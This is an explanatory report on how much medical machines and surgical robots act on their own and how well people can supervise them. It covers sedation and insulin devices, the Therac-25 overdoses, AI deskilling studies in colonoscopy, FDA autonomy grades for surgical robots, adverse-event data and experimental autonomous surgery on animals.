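Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine, gave the sedative propofol to healthy adults during routine examinations of the bowel or stomach. It kept them lightly sedated, a much narrower task than general anesthesia. The FDA approved it in 2013 on the condition that an anesthesia professional was immediately available, though not necessarily in the room.

The machine tracked oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a vibrating handset. A patient who stopped responding was probably too deeply sedated, so the machine would not increase the dose. If oxygen fell or breathing stopped, it reduced or stopped the drug, supplied more oxygen and prompted the patient to breathe.

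In a trial of 1,000 patients by Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues (2011), those sedated with Sedasys had smaller and shorter drops in blood oxygen than those given the usual sedatives by the endoscopy team. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in 2016 because of poor sales, so its withdrawal is not evidence that it was unsafe. The requirement for a professional on call also limited its appeal. A hospital would save little if that person covered only one room, but someone covering several might be busy with one patient when another stopped breathing.

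### How much time is there?

To take over, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it, all before the patient suffers serious harm. The times below are rough and vary between patients.

| Problem | Time before serious harm | Could a person take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation that an ICD fails to treat | A few minutes | Only if someone nearby starts resuscitation and has a defibrillator |
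| ICD about to give a needless shock | Seconds | Almost never |
| Too much insulin | Often half an hour to a few hours | Usually, if the user is awake or an alarm wakes them |
| No insulin | Several hours | Usually, with a spare supply |
| Breathing stops during sedation | One to several minutes | Yes, if trained staff are in the room |

RAPS similarly classifies a medical device under *no control* instead of *supervisory control* if the user can't intervene in time, even if a person is watching it. A machine with a stop button may therefore still lack useful human supervision.

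A patient may not be able to use all the time that insulin allows for taking over. Suppose a pump wrongly delivers 2 units at 3 a.m. to the patient in the example, whose glucose is 130. Without food, their glucose could fall to about 30 over the next few hours. An alarm at 70 would leave time to eat, and sugar starts to work within about 15 minutes. But if the patient sleeps through the alarm, the falling glucose can confuse them and make them steadily less able to treat themselves. The other two machines treat patients who are in cardiac arrest or under sedation and can't take over at all, so someone else has to be there.

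For Sedasys, the nurse and doctor in the room mattered more than the anesthesia professional on call. If that professional needed two minutes to arrive, the nurse and doctor had to open the airway and help the patient breathe until then. They also had an advantage over insulin users, because propofol wears off within minutes once the machine stops.

### The Therac-25

Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, could stop or restart it from a console. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six people in the United States and Canada, at least three of whom died as a result. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

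The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a much stronger beam, which had to pass through a metal target and a filter before it reached the patient. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to electrons so quickly that part of the software did not register the change. The machine fired with the wrong settings and delivered roughly 100 times the prescribed dose to a small area in less than a second.

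The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". The manual did not usefully explain the message, and the dose display indicated that the patient had received far too little. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had after many minor faults, and the machine fired again. The patient, who died five months later, had felt the first dose as an electric shock and was trying to get up. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

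No human could have stopped the first dose. The operator could have prevented the second, because the machine had paused, but everything on the screen suggested that she should continue. Even a more careful operator might have pressed the key. RAPS describes this general problem as a lack of situational awareness, meaning that operators don't know enough about the state of the device when they intervene.

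The manufacturer had also removed a protection that didn't depend on the operator. An older model, the Therac-20, had a related software fault, but independent circuits prevented the beam from firing with the wrong settings, so the fault blew fuses and hurt nobody. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection.

### Do doctors lose skill when a machine helps?

A person who takes over needs the skill to do the job, as well as enough time and information. Someone who rarely does the job unaided may get worse at it, which researchers call *deskilling*.

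The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors were experts, averaging almost 28 years of experience.

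In the three months before they began using AI, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the drop. When they used AI, the rate was 25.3%.

The detection rate was 28.4% before AI was introduced. Afterward, it was 22.4% in colonoscopies without AI and 25.3% in those with it. Comparing only the last two rates would make AI seem to improve detection, although both are below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit in randomized trials may come from doctors doing worse on the cases without AI.

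The study was observational, though, and a lot else changed at the centres. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

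Part of the drop could also be a return to normal after an unusually good period, since detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. The drop is worrying, but the study can't establish that AI caused it, and in a reply to critics Budzyń and colleagues called the work hypothesis-generating.

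A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
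|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

As a group, the less experienced doctors seem to have neither lost nor gained skill. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. When the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the gain that the group appeared to keep after they stopped using AI almost disappeared.

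The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, so they may have relaxed on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors knew that the AI was gone, and any bad habits had time to fade. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

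Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but they studied only six people. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomized trials, found that AI helps trainees while it is on, and named their later performance without it as the priority for research.

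Findings from colonoscopy apply only partly to the machines in this section, because the doctor still holds the instrument and looks at the screen. A user of a fully closed-loop insulin pump may go for months without calculating a dose. If the software also estimates the user's sensitivity to insulin, the user may not know how much to inject when the pump fails. Nobody seems to have measured how often this causes harm, but a written backup plan with current doses would be a simple precaution.

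### Which remedies help?

**Hard limits**, such as the circuits in the Therac-20, are the most dependable remedy because they work even if nobody is watching. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) recommends that any autonomous system operate only within a "safety envelope", a clear boundary for safe operation.

A good limit is harder to choose for insulin than for a radiation beam. Suppose a pump may give at most 2 units of automatic correction in an hour. For the patient in the example, that lowers glucose by about 100 mg/dL, which is useful if glucose starts at 250 and could be fatal if it starts at 120. A limit that varies with the current reading is safer, but it depends on the sensor being right. A very low fixed limit would leave many patients with high glucose.

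**Fallback states** put the machine into a safer mode when something fails, which gives people time to respond. For Sedasys, stopping the drug was usually safe. An insulin pump has no single action that is always safe, because stopping insulin prevents low blood sugar but can cause ketoacidosis if delivery stays off too long. ItsRecalled describes a recall of Tandem's Mobi pump, whose software could wrongly detect a broken vibration motor and stop all insulin delivery. Mugglehead's *FDA issues recall notice for Tandem Mobi insulin pumps* reports four serious injuries. The motor only makes the pump buzz, so continuing to deliver insulin while sounding an alarm would probably have been safer.

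A fallback mode can also do too little. An FDA record from March 2026 describes a fault in Beta Bionics pumps that could delay sensor readings and then switch the pump to dosing without the sensor. In that mode, the pump gave background insulin and any meal doses the user requested, but it did not correct high glucose or pause for low glucose unless the user entered a blood glucose reading. This design is reasonable if users know about the change and have a meter with them, but a sleeping user doesn't know about the change and can't use a meter.

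**Alarms** help people notice a problem, and good ones also help them understand it. "Malfunction 54" alerted the operator to a problem but didn't explain it. She needed to know that the machine couldn't confirm the dose, that the patient might have had too much, and that she must check on him before continuing. The machine should also have been impossible to restart until she had. Frequent false alarms can undo these benefits, as they do with sepsis alerts, so an alarm that wakes someone at night needs to be right most of the time.

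**Practice without the machine** is the only one of these remedies that directly maintains skill. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors did about as well without AI, so their practising on real patients would do little harm. Less experienced doctors could miss polyps in about eight more patients per 100, which is a good reason for them to start with simulation.

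To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital's audit would need about 800 colonoscopies without AI in each of the two periods it compares. Few doctors do that many in a few months, so the hospital would have to pool its doctors' results and might not learn which doctors had got worse. For machines that leave staff only minutes to take over, simulated emergencies can give a faster answer. Staff could stop a sedation machine without warning during a drill on a mannequin, time how long the team takes to get the mannequin breathing, and compare the result with how long a real patient would have.

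## How much do the surgical robots now in hospitals do on their own?

Most surgical robots now in hospitals do very little on their own. A surgeon steers the instruments throughout the operation, and the robot copies or steadies the surgeon's movements. A few cut tissue by themselves, but they follow a plan or settings that a surgeon has approved, and someone watches and can stop them.

### A robot that copies the surgeon's hands

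The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, is teleoperated. The surgeon sits at a console near the patient, watches a magnified three-dimensional image from a camera inside the body, and moves a pair of hand controls. Motors reproduce these movements in small jointed instruments that enter the body through short incisions. Petrella and Rizzo write in *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) that the surgeon controls every movement.

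The software adjusts the surgeon's movements before the instruments carry them out, but it doesn't decide where to cut. It filters out tremor and can scale movements down, for example from three centimetres at the console to one centimetre in the patient. The instruments stay still unless the surgeon is looking into the viewer. If the system detects a fault it can't correct, it stops, and the team has to restart it or finish the operation another way.

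A surgeon who fully controls the instruments can still lack information. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) notes that until the da Vinci 5 came out in 2024, da Vinci surgeons couldn't feel how hard they were pulling on tissue and had to judge the force by eye. A surgeon who sits apart from the patient may also be slower to notice bleeding.

### Milling bone for a new knee

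TSolution One, from the Californian company THINK Surgical, shapes the ends of the thighbone and shinbone to fit an artificial knee. Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, describe how they use it in Singapore:

1. The patient has a CT scan. The surgeon chooses an implant and positions it on a computer model of the bones, which takes 15 to 20 minutes.
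2. In the operating theatre, the surgeon opens the knee and pins both bones to a frame attached to the robot.
3. The surgeon touches a series of points on the bones with a probe, and the software uses them to line up the plan with the real leg.
4. The surgeon starts the robot, which mills both bones while running water cools them.
5. The surgeon checks the fit, balances the soft tissue around the joint and cements the implant in place.

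The surgeon can stop the cutter at any time with a button. The robot can't tell bone from other tissue, so the surgeon has to keep soft tissue out of its path or stop the robot. According to *Advanced surgical tool*, a review of surgical robots, the robot can also pause cutting by itself and sound an alarm.

Bone suits this kind of automation because, unlike a bowel, it keeps its shape. A cut planned on last week's scan is still correct today if the leg is clamped and lined up properly. The goal is also easy to specify, since the bone has to match an implant of known dimensions.

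Even so, the robot often fails to finish. Liow and colleagues abandoned the robotic procedure in 10% of their patients, and they cite a rate of 22% elsewhere. Commonly, the system registers the knee as outside the cutter's range. The surgeon then has to complete the operation by hand, which carries risk. After one such switch, the shinbone part of a patient's implant was too far to one side, and the patient needed another operation 20 months later. A hospital that buys this robot therefore still needs surgeons who can do the whole operation without it.

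### Removing prostate tissue with water

AquaBeam, from PROCEPT BioRobotics, treats an enlarged prostate, which can block the flow of urine. The surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and locks it in position, while an ultrasound probe in the rectum shows the prostate live. The surgeon marks landmarks on that image and sets the angle and depth of the cut. The surgeon then presses a foot pedal to start a high-speed jet of salt water, which sweeps through the planned volume and removes the tissue. The cutting takes about four to five minutes, according to *Minimally invasive treatments for benign prostatic hyperplasia*.

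The surgeon watches the progress on the screen and can intervene. The FDA's decision authorizing the device, reproduced in Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* (2017), required that doctors be trained to override or stop the jet.

The prostate is soft, so an old scan would be a poor guide, but live ultrasound shows its current shape. The task is also fairly simple to define, because the tissue to be removed is one continuous volume with a border the surgeon can draw. Stopping the bleeding is harder to automate. The heated instrument surgeons traditionally use to remove this tissue also seals blood vessels, but *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia* explains that a water jet does not, so the surgeon may have to seal them separately afterwards.

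The company's newer model, HYDROS, has an optional AI feature that does part of the planning by outlining the prostate and placing four landmarks along it (FDA, 2024). The surgeon can move the landmarks and must authorize the treatment on a dedicated screen. The feature probably saves time, but a surgeon who uses it reviews a finished outline instead of drawing one, which makes automation bias possible.

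HYDROS also removes one of the surgeon's choices. The software protects a zone around a small mound in the urethra, near the openings of the ejaculatory ducts. Surgeons could change the orientation of this zone on AquaBeam, but they can't on HYDROS.

### Harvesting hair

ARTAS, from Venus Concept, collects hair follicles from the scalp so that a doctor can transplant them to a bald area. The doctor chooses the area and the settings, starts the robot and can pause it. According to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, cameras then track individual follicles, and the software lines up the tool with each one at a suitable angle and adjusts when the patient moves.

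A doctor approves the general plan but not each extraction. A session may involve more than a thousand extractions, which makes the work tedious for a person. The targets are visible on the surface, and a badly aimed punch will usually ruin only one follicle, whereas the same small error near the spinal cord could paralyse someone.

### Forty-nine robots and none at Level 4

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* identified 49 surgical robots in FDA records from 2015 to December 2023 and graded each by its most autonomous function.

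| Level | Robots | Robots with clinical data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (robot assistance) | 42 (86%) | 13 | da Vinci |
| 2 (task autonomy) | 4 (8%) | 3 | AquaBeam |
| 3 (conditional autonomy) | 3 (6%) | 3 | TSolution One, ARTAS |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | – | – |

Only 19 of the 49 robots (39%) had clinical data. Most manufacturers got their robots cleared by showing that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which often doesn't require a trial in patients. All three of the more autonomous Level 3 robots had clinical data, compared with 31% of those at Level 1.

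These are percentages of robot models, not of operations. Da Vinci is very widely used, so the surgeon probably steers the robot in more than 86% of robotic operations.

The figures also provide little evidence that surgical robots are steadily becoming more autonomous. TSolution One is a renamed and updated version of ROBODOC, which surgeons first used in 1992. The FDA first cleared the other two Level 3 robots, ARTAS and a machine for prostate biopsies, in 2011.

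Several clearances since December 2023 have been for new versions of existing designs. The FDA cleared HYDROS in August 2024 and again in October 2025, and cleared AquaBeam again in June 2026. Innolitics' *TSolution® One Total Knee Application* (2020), an entry since updated, lists a March 2026 clearance for TMINI, a bone-cutting tool that the surgeon holds while a motor corrects for hand movements. HYDROS is the most interesting of these for the question of control because its software can use the patient's images to propose part of a plan, which the surgeon may then revise. This seems to move it at least some way from Level 2 towards Level 3.

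### Is laser eye surgery Level 4?

*Surgery 4.0*, a perspective article from August 2026, argues that highly autonomous surgery is already routine. It gives laser surgery to correct eyesight the same Level 4 grade as bone milling. The surgeon enters the settings and positions the patient's eye under the machine. One laser then cuts a flap in the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and another reshapes the tissue, both in a programmed sequence. The article argues the same about radiosurgery, in which a machine aims a planned dose of radiation at a target in the brain.

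*Surgery 4.0* considers only who makes the cut, while the review of FDA-cleared robots also considers who makes the plan and whether the robot can finish the operation without help. TSolution One fails that last requirement if surgeons have to take over in 10% of operations. A laser that follows the surgeon's settings would fit the review's description of Level 2. The review excluded radiosurgery because it involves no incision.

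*Surgery 4.0* is right that patients already let a machine cut them without a surgeon's hand on the tool. But the Level 4 label could mislead them about how much judgment the machine has. If a surgeon enters the wrong prescription, the laser will still follow it precisely. The lower grade is more useful to someone trying to prevent such an accident because it makes clear that a human still has to get the plan right.

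### Reports of deaths and malfunctions

The FDA keeps a public database, MAUDE, of incidents involving medical devices. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a report describes a death or injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Manufacturers and hospitals have to file these reports, while doctors and patients can file them voluntarily.

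Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, collected 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013 about robots for keyhole surgery, mainly da Vinci. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years. Some kinds of malfunction were especially common:

| Problem | Reports | Classed as injuries | Classed as deaths |
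|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical sparks or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved without a command or failed to work properly | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Loss or blurring of the picture | 275 | 18 | 0 |

A robot that is not meant to act on its own can still move without a command. Keenan and colleagues list a lawsuit over a gallbladder operation in which a robotic arm reportedly moved spontaneously and tore the patient's liver. But many of the reports concern broken or sparking instruments, which can hurt a patient whether a surgeon or a program controls the robot.

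Dividing 144 deaths by 1.75 million operations gives about eight deaths per 100,000 operations, but for several reasons the data can't show that the robot kills patients at that rate.

- Many incidents never reach the database. The reports imply a malfunction in 0.46% of operations, while hospitals that published their own records found an average of 3%, more than six times as many.
- A report doesn't establish the cause. Among 86 deaths reported by 2012, the reporters attributed 43 to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's history and six to staff mistakes. They gave no usable cause for the other 27.
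- Reporting habits change. Reports rose sharply by 2013, after the manufacturer altered its practices and the press took an interest in robotic surgery.

Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable for total harm during or after robotic surgery, but not for harm the robot causes, because many of these patients might have died after manual surgery too. More recent counts have the same problem. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports about hip robots from 2017 to 2021, and more than half of the events were hardware failures. Judging whether that is a lot would require the number of operations and a comparison with manual surgery.

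From 2007 to 2013, there were about 52 reported deaths per 100,000 robotic operations on the heart, chest, head and neck, compared with about six per 100,000 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Differences in reporting could explain some of this gap. But a ninefold difference with the same kind of robot, at the same level of autonomy, suggests that the risk depends heavily on the type of operation.

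### Trials against manual surgery

Unlike accident reports, trials can compare robotic surgery with the same operation done by hand. The most worrying trial tested ROBODOC, a robot that hollowed out the thighbone for the implant in hip replacements. *Evidence for robots* describes this trial, in which Honl and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or manual surgery. The system failed in 18% of the robotic operations, and the surgeons finished them by hand.

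*Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports results from the same trial. The new hip dislocated in 11 patients (18%) after robotic surgery and three (4%) after manual surgery. Nine patients in the robotic group (15%) and two in the manual group (3%) needed a repeat operation. These percentages seem to leave out the 13 or so patients whose robotic surgery failed. Even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, the dislocation rate among everyone assigned to the robot would be about 15%, still four times the manual rate. One plausible explanation is damage to the muscles that hold the hip in place, since the robot couldn't distinguish muscle from bone.

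Other results were better for ROBODOC. In a trial by Nishihara and colleagues, five patients' thighbones broke while surgeons shaped them by hand, significantly more than with the robot. A broader analysis of randomized hip trials, *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, found no significant difference in total complications between robotic and manual surgery, but more dislocations with robots, 12 compared with four. The analysis probably includes the trial by Honl and colleagues, in which case 11 of the 12 dislocations came from that trial.

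Hip robots may have improved since then. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a systematic review, cites a study of more than 16,000 matched patients in which 0.09% of those who had robot-assisted surgery and 0.39% of those who had manual surgery returned to hospital with a dislocation. However, the patients were not randomly assigned, and with most hip robots now in use, the surgeon still holds the tool. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether autonomous milling has become safer.

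ROBODOC and its successor position knee implants accurately, but patients may not notice much benefit. Liow and colleagues found no legs more than three degrees out of line after robotic surgery, compared with 19.4% after manual surgery, yet most studies they review found no significant difference in how well the knee worked. Alignment was less impressive in the trial behind the American clearance of the knee version, described in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019), where 13% of 115 knees were at least three degrees off the plan. None of the patients had any of seven serious complications, which puts the 95% upper bound on their combined rate at about 2.6%. That is reassuring, but the trial had no manual group and relied on published results from other patients for comparison.

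In a randomized trial of 181 men, AquaBeam improved symptoms about as much as the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes the tissue with a heated instrument. Complications that met the trial's definition affected 25% of the AquaBeam group and 40% of the standard group. Most of the difference came from retrograde ejaculation, in which semen enters the bladder. It affected 11.3% of the AquaBeam group and 36.4% of the standard group. The trial can't show how much of this benefit came from automation, because AquaBeam also used water instead of heat.

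The same robot has caused serious harm outside that trial. In *First Multi-Center All-Comers Study for the Aquablation Procedure*, 14 patients (7.9%) returned to the operating theatre because of bleeding, and one had a perforated rectum and needed a temporary colostomy. Bleeding seems to depend partly on what the surgeon does after the robot finishes. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the safety and efficacy of Aquablation* found that 2.5% of patients overall needed a blood transfusion, compared with 1.5% in studies where surgeons sealed the bleeding points near the bladder.

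### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

So far, more autonomous surgical robots have not consistently caused more harm. ROBODOC did worse than surgeons at one important part of hip replacement, but AquaBeam caused fewer complications than the standard prostate operation. Far more deaths have been reported with da Vinci than in these trials of ROBODOC and AquaBeam, but surgeons have used da Vinci on far more patients, including some having heart surgery.

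No trial described here changed only the level of autonomy. A fair test would randomly assign patients to have either the surgeon or the robot guide the cutting tool, with the same plan and tool in both groups. Comparing THINK Surgical's two knee robots would come fairly close, since both work from a CT-based plan but the surgeon holds TMINI and not the other robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious injuries from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group, roughly 30 times as many as in the ROBODOC hip trial.

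## How close is surgery with no surgeon in control?

No robot can yet perform a whole operation on a person without a surgeon in control. In laboratories, robots have completed one stage of an operation on organs from dead pigs without help. They have also completed short procedures in a few live animals with a surgeon standing by. Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). There seems to be no public report of a robot using skills learned from examples to cut or stitch a human patient by itself.

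### Why soft tissue is harder than bone

Unlike a clamped bone, soft tissue changes shape during surgery. Bowel moves when the patient breathes, contracts by itself and stretches when an instrument pulls on it, so each action can move the target of the next one. Blood from cuts can cover the spot the robot needs to see. Fat often hides important ducts and blood vessels, and their layout differs between patients.

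*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a 2021 article on autonomous surgery, compares the surgical instrument to a self-driving car and the patient's anatomy to the road. By then, researchers had made most of their progress on the instrument. The article describes the anatomy as the main obstacle, partly because different organs can have similar textures.

Even bone is harder for a robot to cut when it has no fixed path to follow. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 21 knee replacements to train a model that chooses its own cutting movements from images and tracking data. On an artificial knee, it averaged 86% success over the six standard cuts. Hospital robots that mill bone owe much of their reliability to following a fixed plan, so their record is weak evidence of how well a robot would do if it chose each movement itself.

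### Stitching a pig's bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), developed at Johns Hopkins University, was an early attempt to automate a difficult soft-tissue task. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) used it to join two ends of small bowel through small openings in the abdomen. Uneven or loose stitches can let the contents of the bowel leak into the abdomen.

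The robot had a lot of help:

1. The team hung the two ends of bowel in position and put markers on the corners that a near-infrared camera could see even through a little blood.
2. Software tracked the markers, waited for the pause between breaths and mapped the tissue in three dimensions.
3. The software proposed stitching plans, and an operator chose one.
4. The robot placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.
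5. The robot measured the tissue again. If it had shifted by more than 3 millimetres, the software asked the operator to start a new plan.

If a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the robot's position and repeated it. Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with surgeons on artificial bowel, which a machine moved to imitate breathing:

| | STAR | Surgeons with a da Vinci robot | Surgeons with hand-held instruments |
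|---|---|---|---|
| Joins completed | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 32 minutes | 51 minutes |

STAR's stitches were more even, and it needed fewer corrections. But it was much slower than the surgeons using a da Vinci, mainly because of the time spent on planning and supervision.

The team then used STAR on four live pigs. For safety, a person approved each firing of the needle, so this was approval before action rather than autonomy. STAR placed 57 of 86 stitches correctly on the first attempt (66%), and the operator adjusted the other 29. The joins took 62 minutes on average. A surgeon who operated on one pig by hand took 26 minutes and placed 12 of 21 stitches correctly on the first attempt (57%).

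After a week, the researchers tested how much pressure each join could hold, up to a limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's reached the limit, but STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins. That seems generous, although with only one pig for comparison, the two weak joins could have been bad luck.

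### A robot that learned from demonstrations

STAR's engineers designed its routine for one task. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a system, also from Johns Hopkins, that learned by imitating people. The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, or SRT-H, controls a da Vinci robot.

The robot performs one stage of gallbladder removal, an operation American surgeons carry out about 700,000 times a year. It has to close two tubes with clips and cut them: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the artery that supplies the gallbladder. *ImitateCholec*, a dataset for this stage, divides it into 17 tasks. One task is to place the first clip. For this to count as a success, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a project that evaluates surgical robot software in simulation, requires the left arm to pull the gallbladder while the right arm moves the clip applier around the duct and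 closes it. The clip must stay on when the applier opens, and the right arm must then move out of the way.

The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) describes about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. ImitateCholec, which appears to contain the same recordings, has about 20 hours of data, or roughly four seconds per demonstration. Each demonstration pairs camera images with the operator's movements, and the software learns to make similar movements in response to similar images.

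A small error can take a robot trained by imitation into a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse. The team therefore recorded a second set of demonstrations in which the operator deliberately missed a grip or misaligned an instrument, then corrected the mistake.

SRT-H divides the work between two *policies*, programs that choose an action based on what they observe:

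1. The high-level policy looks at the camera images and produces a task instruction in words, such as to place the first clip.
2. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that indicates whether a correction is necessary.
3. If the flag is off, the low-level policy receives the task instruction. If the flag is on, it receives the correction instead.
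4. The low-level policy turns that instruction and the images into movements of the robot's arms, and the cycle continues.

In one test, the clip applier moved towards both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirected it to one of them. In others, the applier overshot its target or the gripper missed the gallbladder, and the robot tried again successfully.

Recovery matters because errors add up over a long procedure. If each of the 17 tasks worked 90% of the time, the robot would complete the whole stage in about 17% of operations. If it could recover from nine out of ten failures, each task would work 99% of the time, and it would complete the stage in about 84% of operations. Kim and colleagues also tested versions without corrective instructions, without the robot's wrist cameras and without the division into two policies. They concluded that the division helped the robot recover.

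People can also step in by speaking to the robot. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* reports that SRT-H can respond to spoken commands from the team and learn from them. A surgeon who sees the gripper drifting could say so, which is much less disruptive than stopping the robot and taking over the controls.

### Eight gallbladders

The team tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, all new to the system. It completed the clipping and cutting on all eight with only routine human help. It also performed well when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, a condition not included in its training. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that it also handled changes in the specimens' position. The trade publication Electronics360 reports that the robot was slower than a surgeon but achieved comparable results.

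This result is impressive, and the robot was much more autonomous than STAR. But with eight successes in eight attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 31%. A robot that completed the stage only 84% of the time would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The test also left out much of what makes the operation dangerous. The gallbladders were on a bench, so there was no bleeding or movement from breathing, and nobody could find out whether a clip would have slipped off days later. In a patient, the surgeon first has to clear away fat and other tissue until both tubes are visible. Some of the worst injuries happen when a surgeon mistakes the main bile duct, which drains the liver, for the cystic duct and cuts it. SRT-H was tested only on the clipping and cutting, so the experiment can't show how often it would make this mistake in a patient with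 inflamed or unusual anatomy.

Other tasks may also be harder to learn. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), the best of several learned systems completed a needle-handling task in only 60% of attempts.

### From the bench to live animals

In the boldest claim about a live animal, the company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot announced that an AI model called Neuron had controlled its Toumai robot during bile duct surgery on a 30-kilogram pig on December 24, 2025. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, says that the robot got 88% of the steps right at the first attempt and corrected the rest during the operation.

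The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* attributes its account to a company statement. There seems to be no scientific paper about the operation yet. Firstpost doesn't give the number of steps, describe the errors or mention how the pig did afterwards. Its headline reads "without any human assistance", but the article credits the robot with "nearly the entire procedure" and doesn't specify who did the rest. Even if everything went as the company described, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

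An experiment in which a robot removed the appendix from live rabbits is much better documented. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations in four rabbits. They trained a policy on these demonstrations, and it then controlled two robot arms operating on four other rabbits.

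The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the policy the phase of the operation, and could take back control at any moment. The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. It was in control for 15 to 34 seconds each time, including 3 to 5 seconds of cutting tissue with an electric current. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position and a safety limit stopped it before it touched anything, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

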